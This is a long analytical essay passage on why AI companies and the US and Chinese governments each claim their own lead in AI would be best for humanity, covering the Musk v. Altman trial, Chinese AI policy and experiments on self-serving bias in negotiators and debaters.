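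Google DeepMind, the company that OpenAI's founders set out to beat, describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, without naming any competitor. This doesn't show that it thinks well of its rivals. It was already ahead in 2015, so it had less need than a newcomer to explain why another company should not be first.

OpenAI's current argument is mostly about power. Altman's *Our principles*, published in April 2026, presents a choice between a future in which a few companies hold power over superintelligence and one in which people in general do, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* explains. OpenAI (2026) repeated in its June policy agenda that it would resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". The draft Charter that Altman sent Musk in 2018 had already promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". But according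 to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), Altman acknowledges that OpenAI is now a much greater force in the world than it was a few years ago, so the company has to explain why its own size isn't part of the problem.

### Musk v. Altman

Two days after Altman published his principles, lawyers in Oakland, California, began arguing before a jury about whether he had betrayed his earlier ones. Musk had sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024 for turning a charity into a business. He wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk and Altman both told the court that they had wanted to develop AGI safely, for humanity's benefit, and under no single person's control. SecurityWeek reports that each side accused the other's leader of seeking that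 control.

Musk, who testified first, said he could have started OpenAI as an ordinary company but had chosen a non-profit "for the public good". According to Axios, he told the court that nobody who hoped to profit from AI should be in charge of it, because it could otherwise end up "killing us all". He said its developers should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns"; he had drafted similar wording for OpenAI's launch in 2015. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company.

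OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, mostly questioned Musk's motives rather than the dangers of AI. Over several hours, he suggested that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge. Musk had said he met President Obama in 2015 to try to warn him about AI, and Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever described the meeting that way. When Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk replied that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe, which would also rule out his own company, xAI.

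Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers pointed out the same tension to Musk's lawyer. She called it "ironic" that Musk, "despite these risks, is creating a company that is in the exact space", according to The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off*. She added that some people would not want to put the future of humanity in Musk's hands, but that the court would not go into that.

A person who fears AI can try to build it first without being a hypocrite if others will build it anyway. Altman proposed doing this in 2015, and Anthropic makes the same argument now. If the judge's remark refuted Musk, it would refute nearly all of his rivals too. But Musk also testified that anyone who seeks a profit from AI is unsafe, and the argument for racing doesn't exempt him from that rule.

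Altman had a similar problem. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he testified that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. He said that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he returned within days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. The people responsible for supervising him could not enforce their decision, whether or not it was wise. This doesn't prove that Altman has sole control, and OpenAI says that its non-profit foundation still governs the business.

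Musk's lawyers also questioned Altman's honesty and brought up his financial stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. When asked whether he always told the truth, Altman answered, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. He too testified that his first concern had always been the mission. He may well believe that, but his stake gives him a very strong reason to believe it.

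Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour as a witness, testified that whoever develops AGI first would have a large and growing advantage, and that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. That criticism applies to Musk as much as to Altman. Later in the trial, when Musk's lawyer complained about an irony in the other side's behaviour, the judge told him that "this entire trial is a giant irony", according to Local News Matters.

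On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found, after about 90 minutes, that Musk had sued too late. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the jury decided he had known about the conduct in question as early as 2021. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. Savitt said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that Musk replied that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and announced an appeal. Both men went further than the verdict, since a jury can find that a claim came too late without deciding why the plaintiff brought it or whether it was true. The antitrust part of the case was still open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI*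 (2026).

### Where the claims match and where they differ

The main claims look alike when set side by side:

| Who, and when | Rival feared | Fault alleged | Virtue claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, 2015–16 | Google and DeepMind | One company or person would control AI | A non-profit that spreads the benefits |
| Brockman and Sutskever, 2017 | Hassabis, and Musk himself | One person could become a dictator | Divided control |
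| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | None named | Commercial pressure | A single product, with safety first |
| Meta, 2025 | Unnamed others in the industry | Central direction of superintelligence | A superintelligence for each person |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Developers less focused on safety | Carelessness | Safety work at the frontier |
| OpenAI, 2026 | A few powerful companies | Concentrated power | Access for everyone |
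| Musk in court, 2026 | OpenAI | Profit-seeking and a broken promise | Concern for safety and the public good |
| Musk to Cursor staff, 2026 | Other AI developers | None reported | None reported, beyond being first |
| Google DeepMind's mission statement | None named | None | Responsible development |

Most of the rival AI companies promise to benefit humanity. Most of their criticisms of each other are that a rival would keep too much power or take too little care. Companies that make the same criticism can mean quite different things by it.

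Altman and Zuckerberg both say they want to distribute power, and both mostly mean that many people should be able to use a very capable AI. As The Decoder points out, Altman doesn't offer a world of many competing providers as an alternative to concentrated power, so OpenAI could remain a central supplier and still call the result decentralised. In 2016, by contrast, Brockman wrote in a draft reply to Wired magazine that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check, which requires that nobody, including OpenAI, be far ahead. In 2017 he and Sutskever asked Musk to divide control within the company. That is different from widening access, because a company could give the whole world access to its AI while one person decided how that AI behaved.

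OpenAI's position on openness changed less than its name suggests. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that giving AI away might make the world more dangerous. Sutskever partly agreed. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied only "Yup". Brockman also wrote in a draft for Wired that OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology later, but he did not mention recruitment. Meta has moved in the same direction. Zuckerberg argued for releasing models openly in 2024, and a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about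 what it released. A company can more easily claim openness as a virtue while its models are neither very dangerous nor very valuable.

The companies differ more clearly on profit, and outsiders can check some of the differences because legal structures are partly public. OpenAI began as a charity, and its non-profit foundation now oversees a business that investors value at $852 billion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Musk described no such restraint on xAI in his testimony, and Google and Meta answer to ordinary shareholders. Safe Superintelligence also has investors, but promises to keep them from hurrying it. A company that rejects profit might have purer motives but no effect on who wins. Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then working for Musk at Tesla, gave a reason in 2018. He wrote to Musk that an organisation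 without enough money can't seriously compete with Google, and that if it publishes its research anyway it may even help Google "for free".

The companies' claims about safety are the hardest to compare, because they disagree about what the danger is. Anthropic worries about both careless developers and AI that escapes its makers' control. Musk now seems to treat loss of control as certain and to care about what the AI will be like afterwards. In his 2026 principles, Altman asks society to deal with "each successive level of AI capability" as it arrives, according to Euronews (2026). That approach depends on dangers appearing gradually enough for people to respond. Anyone who expects a sudden jump will think it reckless, but people who expect gradual progress may see more recklessness in a secretive company with a single product, because outsiders would learn nothing until the end.

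Many of the companies' specific claims can therefore be true at the same time. OpenAI could be the best at giving people access, Anthropic the most careful and Safe Superintelligence the least commercial. The claims conflict only when each company concludes that it should lead, which requires deciding how much each virtue matters. The companies tend to give the most weight to whatever they think they are best at. That may be innocent, since people who care most about safety might well start a company devoted to it. But it means a company can describe its strengths honestly and accurately and still be wrong about who should win.

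None of these statements gives a figure for *v*, either. Musk's "really bad news" could describe a world slightly worse than one in which OpenAI wins or one barely better than extinction, and the two would justify taking very different risks. Brockman came closest in 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI should lose a close race rather than destroy the world, but he didn't say how small the chance of destruction would have to be before OpenAI should race.

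## What the United States and China say about winning

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about which of them should lead, but both say democracies should build the most powerful AI before authoritarian governments do. Chinese officials say American dominance is the danger and that China wants every country to benefit from AI.

The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner described a similar pattern during the Cold War. He worked in the United States but spoke Russian, so when he toured the Soviet Union in the summer of 1960 he could talk to strangers without an interpreter. In *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), he reported that Soviet citizens described America much as Americans described the Soviet Union. People in each country thought that the other country's government was the aggressor, that it exploited and deceived its own people, and that those people didn't really support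 it. They also thought that it couldn't be trusted and that its policies verged on madness.

His evidence was a summer of conversations, and people in a one-party state may not tell a foreigner what they think. The resemblance also does not show that the two governments were equally bad, since one side's picture could have been much more accurate than the other's. But it does suggest that people tend to make these accusations largely regardless of what the rival is like. If so, the accusations alone are weak evidence against the rival.

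### The American case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the fullest American cases for winning the AI race in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than ten years. In the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead was in that war.

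He fears that with that lead, the Chinese Communist Party could impose its will abroad and make its rule at home permanent. Earlier dictators depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them, but robots programmed to obey would not rebel. AI could also check every citizen for disloyalty, using near-perfect lie detection. He cites the Party's detention of a million Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong as evidence of what it might do with such power.

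Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants people to remain free to experiment and correct their mistakes. This argument doesn't depend on American values being better, and it is impartial in the sense used earlier, since someone in Nairobi could accept it too. He also admits that he doesn't know the Party's intentions and that it might "behave responsibly on the international stage" even with a superintelligence, but he doesn't want to rely on that.

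He also argues that a long lead would help prevent accidents, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could stop for six months to make its AI safe. Once it was clear that America would win, he would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and stop trying to catch up, and in return America would share the peaceful benefits of AI and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this proposal at length. China would have to rely on America's promise just when America had the least need to keep it. Brockman and Sutskever had the same worry about Musk in 2017, when he asked for control of OpenAI and said he would give it up later.

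Amodei's plan relies on a coalition of democracies, which he calls an "entente". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which summarises his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, the allies would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The phrase is unlikely to reassure the Chinese Communist Party, because 1991 is the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power.

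"AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote in a January 2026 essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He described China as second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, with an autocratic government that already runs "a high-tech surveillance state". He considers a possible future in which a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship can see everything anyone does, according to *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay that criticises him. But he also wrote that AI companies were the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and called it "somewhat awkward" to say so as the head of one. He wants absolute limits on democracies too, including a ban on using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens. He also recommends using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to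 The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

Anthropic has based a fairly specific policy on these fears. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* warns of an "authoritarian triumph" built on American computing power, and urges Washington not to make it easier for China to catch up. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor within America's control.

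Altman similarly wrote in a Washington Post article of July 2024 that either the United States and its allies would shape AI or authoritarian governments would, with no third option. If authoritarian governments led, he expected them to force companies to hand over users' data, spy on their own citizens in new ways and build better cyberweapons. This prediction is milder than Aschenbrenner's, because people could still recover from more spying and hacking, whereas Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Neither gives a figure for *v*, the value of a rival's victory, but Aschenbrenner's would presumably be much lower.

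The Trump administration talks more openly about national advantage. The first line of its July 2025 AI Action Plan states that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In September 2026, Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Neither statement explains why anyone outside America should want America to win. Vice President Vance came closer in a 2025 speech in Paris, where he warned that authoritarian regimes had already used AI for surveillance and for propaganda meant to undermine other countries' security (quoted in Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

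Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote in 2026 that the threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard." Taken literally, "any nation" includes democracies such as Canada and Japan, so his objection is not about dictatorship.

Some of the administration's advisers didn't have AGI in mind. Sriram Krishnan called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction", according to Transformer. David Sacks said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." On that view, a Chinese victory would mean that most countries bought Chinese chips and used Chinese models. Americans might lose a great deal of money and influence, but it isn't obvious that people in other countries, such as Brazil, would be worse off.

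### The Chinese case

China's official position is that no country should dominate AI. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, one day after the United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports. According to the Initiative, every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. China also opposes technological monopolies, exclusive groups based on ideology, and coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The text does not name the United States, but these objections are clearly directed at it.

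The Initiative also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs or social systems. More than two years later, Amodei proposed degrading autocracies from the inside, which is close to what China had objected to. He would answer that weakening a dictatorship is different from weakening a democracy. The Initiative does not allow for that distinction, which benefits a one-party state.

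In July 2025, three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The same day, China published its own Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for shared infrastructure, open-source software and help for developing countries. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Xi promoted the idea at a summit of Pacific countries that autumn, saying that AI should be a public good for the whole world.

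In these documents, an American victory would mean that Washington decided who could buy chips, that poorer countries fell further behind and that foreign AI was used to meddle in other countries' politics. The complaint is serious, but it describes a more unequal version of the present world rather than the end of human freedom. The remedy would also help China, which can't buy the best chips and would gain from a rule against withholding them. As host of a new international organisation, China would also have a good deal of influence over it.

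China states its ambitions more openly in documents about national development. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) compared 81 official American, Chinese and European documents from 2016 to mid-2023. The Chinese documents describe AI as a historic opportunity and part of the country's "rejuvenation". The Chinese government implicitly treats the United States as the leader to catch and eventually surpass, and wants China to be a global AI superpower by 2030. Beijing, like Washington, therefore makes separate arguments about what is good for the nation and for the world.

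After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the two governments used different names for their AI talks. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, according to Reuters, but its own statement referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The difference may mean little, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

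Chinese founders talk about the technology more like Americans than like Chinese officials. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. He said that China couldn't remain a follower forever and ought to contribute to innovation instead of relying on other people's. He defended giving DeepSeek's models away by saying that it earned respect and that secrecy would protect a company only for a while. He expressed national pride, but he did not argue that an American AGI would be a disaster for the world, the way Altman and Amodei do about a Chinese one.

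### Whether China is racing to AGI

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China could still be competing in AI, since a country could want to lead the world in robots, apps and chips without thinking that the first to build superintelligence would gain lasting dominance.

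Chinese policy gives his view considerable support. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its aim is to spread AI through industry and daily life, and its main concerns are economic growth and an ageing population. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread widely and gave nobody a decisive advantage. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a useful tool than a turning point in history.

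China's new five-year plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That is cautious wording for a government that thinks it is in a race. A Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo similarly said that there is some interest in AGI but that it doesn't drive Party policy, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*.

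American companies also spend far more than Chinese ones. Transformer points out that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because Zhipu is a small company and Alibaba promised about $53 billion over three years in 2025. But even that is far less than the largest American companies spend.

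But low spending could mean either that China doesn't want to race or that it can't. Liang told 36Kr that the ban on advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem, and that money never had been. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an analysis, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would have only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic takes the gap as proof that export controls work, though a sceptic about the race could see it as a reason for China to aim at something else. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer chips and less capital it wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers to stake everything on AGI. If she is right, China's priorities could change when its chips improve.

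Beijing's handling of the things it controls is more informative. It hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, which Transformer calls a necessary condition for a serious state effort to build AGI. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips, Beijing made its own companies ask permission to buy them. Beijing probably wants to create demand for Chinese chips. A government can reasonably accept a few years of slower progress in exchange for independence, but not if it expects the race to be decided in those years. This seems to be the best evidence that Beijing hasn't been acting as Aschenbrenner described.

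The evidence on the other side is strongest for Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg headline that Amadori and colleagues cite. Graylin, who thinks that Washington exaggerates the race, concedes that the Chinese state can direct these firms when it believes that vital interests are at stake. The state has wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 since a plan it issued in 2017. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues conclude that the documents they studied reinforce expectations of an intensifying race for leadership. (They stopped in mid-2023, though, so the study can't say much about what either government thinks of AGI now.)

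Nobody outside the Chinese government can rule out a secret programme, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says only that China isn't talking or behaving like a racer "at any rate in public". But people who claim that such a programme exists should provide evidence. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

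Aschenbrenner didn't claim that China was racing in 2024. He wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Party recognized the importance of AGI, and advised Americans to assume that it would. He expected dramatic progress and enormous company valuations to prompt this. Both have since occurred, but most of the evidence about Chinese policy is from before September 2026, when American executives began to speak of AGI as something they already had. His prediction could therefore still prove right in 2027, even if it was wrong in 2025.

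Arbel and Tokson suggest that Americans may also help bring about the race they fear. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the Shanghai conference when Washington published its plan. She recalled a Chinese participant saying the plan's first line, about global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

The people who doubt the race have interests and loyalties of their own. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, and Abiri, who thinks the race rhetoric serves mainly to weaken regulation, teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law in Shenzhen. Transformer discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also paid for some of the institutes that shaped President Biden's chip restrictions. These ties don't change what is in the Chinese documents,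 which anyone can read.

On this evidence, China wants to be the world's leading AI power, and several of its companies want to build AGI. There is much less reason to think its government has been trying to build AGI before the United States does.

### Which parts are a mirror image

Washington and Beijing each present their own leadership in AI as good for the world and the other's as domination. Each warns that the other would use AI to interfere in other countries. Both also offer their technology to the rest of the world, the United States through Sacks's American stack and China through free models. Both want to shape the rules for AI. The American plan includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, while China has proposed a new body based in China.

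Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues found that the European Union also wants influence through AI but accepts being one leader among several. Europe is well behind the United States and China and has little prospect of leading alone, so its stance may not reflect modesty.

China's position may have a similar explanation, since countries that are behind have good reason to argue that nobody should be in front. OpenAI's founders talked most about sharing AI when Google was far ahead of them. Beijing's offer to share AI would be more convincing if China still made it after taking the lead. There are already small signs that this might be difficult. Alibaba isn't in the lead, but according to Graylin it is debating whether to keep giving its models away or protect its revenue.

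The two countries do not share the wish to reach AGI first, at least at the level of government. Their stated fears also differ in scale. Aschenbrenner and Amodei worry about a tyranny that could last forever, while Chinese officials complain about monopolies, blocked chips and interference. If they mean what they say, a Chinese official's *v* for an American victory should be well above Aschenbrenner's for a Chinese one. But diplomatic language is a poor guide to private fears, and a Chinese leader who pictured an "eternal 1991" might put *v* near zero.

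The two sides' positions are only partly symmetrical. The two governments disagree about whose leadership would be better for the world, whether or not both are racing. But "they won't stop, so we can't" is a factual claim about what the other side is doing, and the evidence for it is weaker than most Americans in this debate assume. Refuting it might not change their minds, because in the earlier worked example, a side whose *v* was 0.5 did better by racing even when its rival held back.

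### People who reject the claim

Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, told CNN in 2025 that it "does not matter" whether China or the United States gets there first. The Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* attacked him for failing to understand either China or the threat. Huang also had a commercial interest, since export controls stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, one of its largest markets. Later that year he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the race, then said in a statement the same day that it was vital for America to win.

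Huang's remarks are hard to combine into one view of who ought to win, but all of them are compatible with letting Nvidia sell more chips. That is a good reason to give his opinion little weight, though what he told CNN could still be right. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because fewer chips in China means weaker competitors there, and its critics accuse it of stoking fear for that purpose.

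Other Americans with less at stake also reject the claim. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge anthology from the Bennett School, includes contributors from diplomacy, civil rights and national security who think the arms-race metaphor itself is a mistake. Graylin argues that the two countries are pursuing different goals. He wants both to focus first on spreading useful AI, and to attempt superintelligence together later, once they know more about managing the risks.

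Some prominent scientists in China do not believe the American route leads to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think that true AGI needs a body and experience of the physical world, according to Transformer. If they are right, the United States could stay ahead on its current route without reaching AGI. Yao also joined Western researchers in Beijing in 2024 in a statement that called on humanity to coordinate against AI catastrophe, as it had with nuclear weapons. Chinese critics of their own government's ambitions are harder to find, but criticising the Party in public is dangerous, so it is hard to tell how many there are.

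In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders shared a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation. American conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing". The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta has funded, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

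## Experiments on how taking a side changes belief

When the head of an AI company says that it would be the best winner, they may believe this because of their job, or they may have taken the job because they already believed it. Someone who already thought Anthropic was the most careful developer had a good reason to join it. Psychologists and economists can separate these explanations by assigning people to sides at random. The two groups should hold similar views beforehand, so a systematic difference afterwards must come from the side they were assigned.

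### How a wish becomes a belief

People can't usually make themselves believe something just because they want it to be true. They need reasons, but wanting it to be true can influence which reasons they look for, how carefully they check them and what standard they judge them by.

Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had pairs of people negotiate, with a costly strike if they failed to agree. Each side's idea of a fair outcome was biased in its own favor. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, report that the negotiators' memories were biased too. Something similar can happen when people look for new information. If a manager asks staff for a rival's safety failures, they will probably produce a long list. If nobody asks for their own company's failures, the rival will look worse even though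 every item on the list is true.

People also examine unwelcome evidence more harshly. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each group found more fault with the study it disliked, and both said they were now surer of their original view. Their criticisms may all have been fair, but they didn't look as hard for flaws in the study they liked.

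People can also choose a standard that favours their own side. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. People thought the ten-hour worker should get $35.24 on average when they were told they were that worker, and $30.29 when it was the other person. Equal hourly pay would have been $35.71, and equal pay for the job $25. Both standards are reasonable, and people gave more weight to the one that favoured them, much as AI companies tend to stress the virtues they think they have.

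Professional negotiators seem to do this too. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study in which researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own. Each side's answers tended to favour its own position, and this bias helped to explain strikes. However, the negotiators had not been randomly assigned to their sides. The economist David Autor, in his lecture slides on this research, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), also raises the possibility that they chose their answers strategically.

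Arguing for a position can also persuade the person arguing, which Schwardmann and colleagues call self-persuasion. They discuss two explanations. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers think people deceive themselves in order to persuade others, because someone who believes what they are saying shows fewer signs of lying. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think human reasoning developed for persuading others, so it produces mostly arguments for one's own side, and people come to believe these arguments as a side effect.

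### A lawsuit with the roles drawn by lot

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues based several experiments on a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist hit by a car sued the driver for $100,000. No witness saw the collision, and the driver admitted drinking earlier that day but may not have been impaired. The researchers randomly assigned participants to play the motorcyclist or the driver, and gave both sides the same 27 pages about the case. Participants then guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and said what settlement would be fair.

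Participants had a financial incentive to guess honestly and settle quickly. In the version Autor describes, a guess within $5,000 of the judge's award earned a dollar. Each pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with every $10,000 in the case worth one real dollar. Each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they didn't agree within that time, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

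In the first of these experiments, in 1993, the motorcyclists guessed an award $14,527 higher on average than the drivers did, a gap of almost half the actual award. Their ideas of a fair settlement differed by $17,709. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, add that each side remembered more arguments in its own favour and expected a judge to find those arguments stronger. Pairs who disagreed more about the award took longer to settle and were more likely to fail to reach a settlement.

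This didn't prove that biased guesses made the talks fail, because stubborn people might both guess selfishly and refuse to compromise. A second experiment, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), therefore varied when people learned their roles. Some knew their role before they read the papers, and others learned it only after they had read them and made their guesses. Talks failed in 28 per cent of pairs in the first group and 6 per cent in the second. Both groups had the same interests by the time they negotiated, but only the first had read the evidence knowing whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver. One likely explanation is that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards.

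A later replication found a much smaller effect, so the original numbers are probably too high. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found that fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles beforehand. How people weighed the legal arguments accounted for this whole effect. But when Hippel and Hoeppner combined their data with the original results, the hypothesis of no effect received most of the weight. They still judged the replication a success because the results pointed the same way. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the effect on guesses about the judge fell from 0.93 standard deviations in the original to 0.39 in the replication, and the effect on fairness fell from 1.09 to 0.65.

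### Debaters who argued themselves round

The people in the lawsuit experiments were students who had little practice at seeing both sides. Schwardmann and colleagues wanted to know whether skilled arguers would do better, so they surveyed 473 people from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. Many politicians and lawyers start out in competitions like these. Debaters were randomly assigned to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement. They had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up.

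Just before each debate, the debaters answered three kinds of question. First, they estimated the chance that a factual statement useful to one side was true, for example that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for Britain. Second, they estimated the chance that the side in favour would win most of the other debates on the same motion. This question left out their own debate, so it measured how strong they thought the case was rather than how well they expected to debate. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a cash prize. Third, they divided some money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion.

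At the start of the tournaments, before they knew the motions, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs were about seven percentage points apart, with each group leaning toward the facts that would help its side. Their confidence differed by about six points, but donations barely changed.

The debaters then argued for an hour, during which both sides heard the same arguments. If they had been reasoning impartially, their views should have moved closer together:

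| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence (online competitions only) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

None of these changes was large enough to rule out chance. The debaters had been listening, because the average number of arguments they could give for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Disagreement about the facts between left-wing and right-wing debaters also shrank during the hour. Many of them had been arguing against their own politics, so the debate gave them no reason to defend those views. The gap between the assigned sides may have persisted because the debaters had to keep defending the side they were given. The next day, the effect on factual beliefs was still about 80 per cent as large, although the debaters had since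 argued about at least one other topic.

Paying more for accuracy made no clear difference. At the two online competitions, the prize was €5 for some questions and €50 for others. With the larger prize, the gap in factual beliefs was slightly wider. The gap in confidence fell from about nine points to five, but that could also have been chance. More experienced debaters shifted less than half as much in their factual beliefs as less experienced ones, but no less in their confidence.

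The competitions' judges predicted in advance how far the two sides would diverge. They expected a gap of 10.5 points on the facts, while the actual gap at those competitions was 7.8, and they were almost exactly right about confidence. The judges were experienced debaters, so the debating community evidently knows about the bias but still has it.

Schwardmann and colleagues also looked for the cause of these shifts. During preparation, debaters thought of almost one more argument, on average, for their own side than for the other. That imbalance could explain 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the shift in confidence. This fits Mercier and Sperber's account, but leaves more than half of each shift unexplained. The evidence that self-persuasion helps people win was weaker. Debaters whose beliefs already matched their assigned side got slightly better scores, but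 this result was only marginally significant.

The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies, possibly because laboratory researchers choose unusually divisive topics and journals prefer striking results. The effect also varied a lot between motions. The shift in factual beliefs was more than three times the average on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and close to zero on some other motions. Nobody knows where "our victory would be better for the world" would fall in that range.

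### How little it takes

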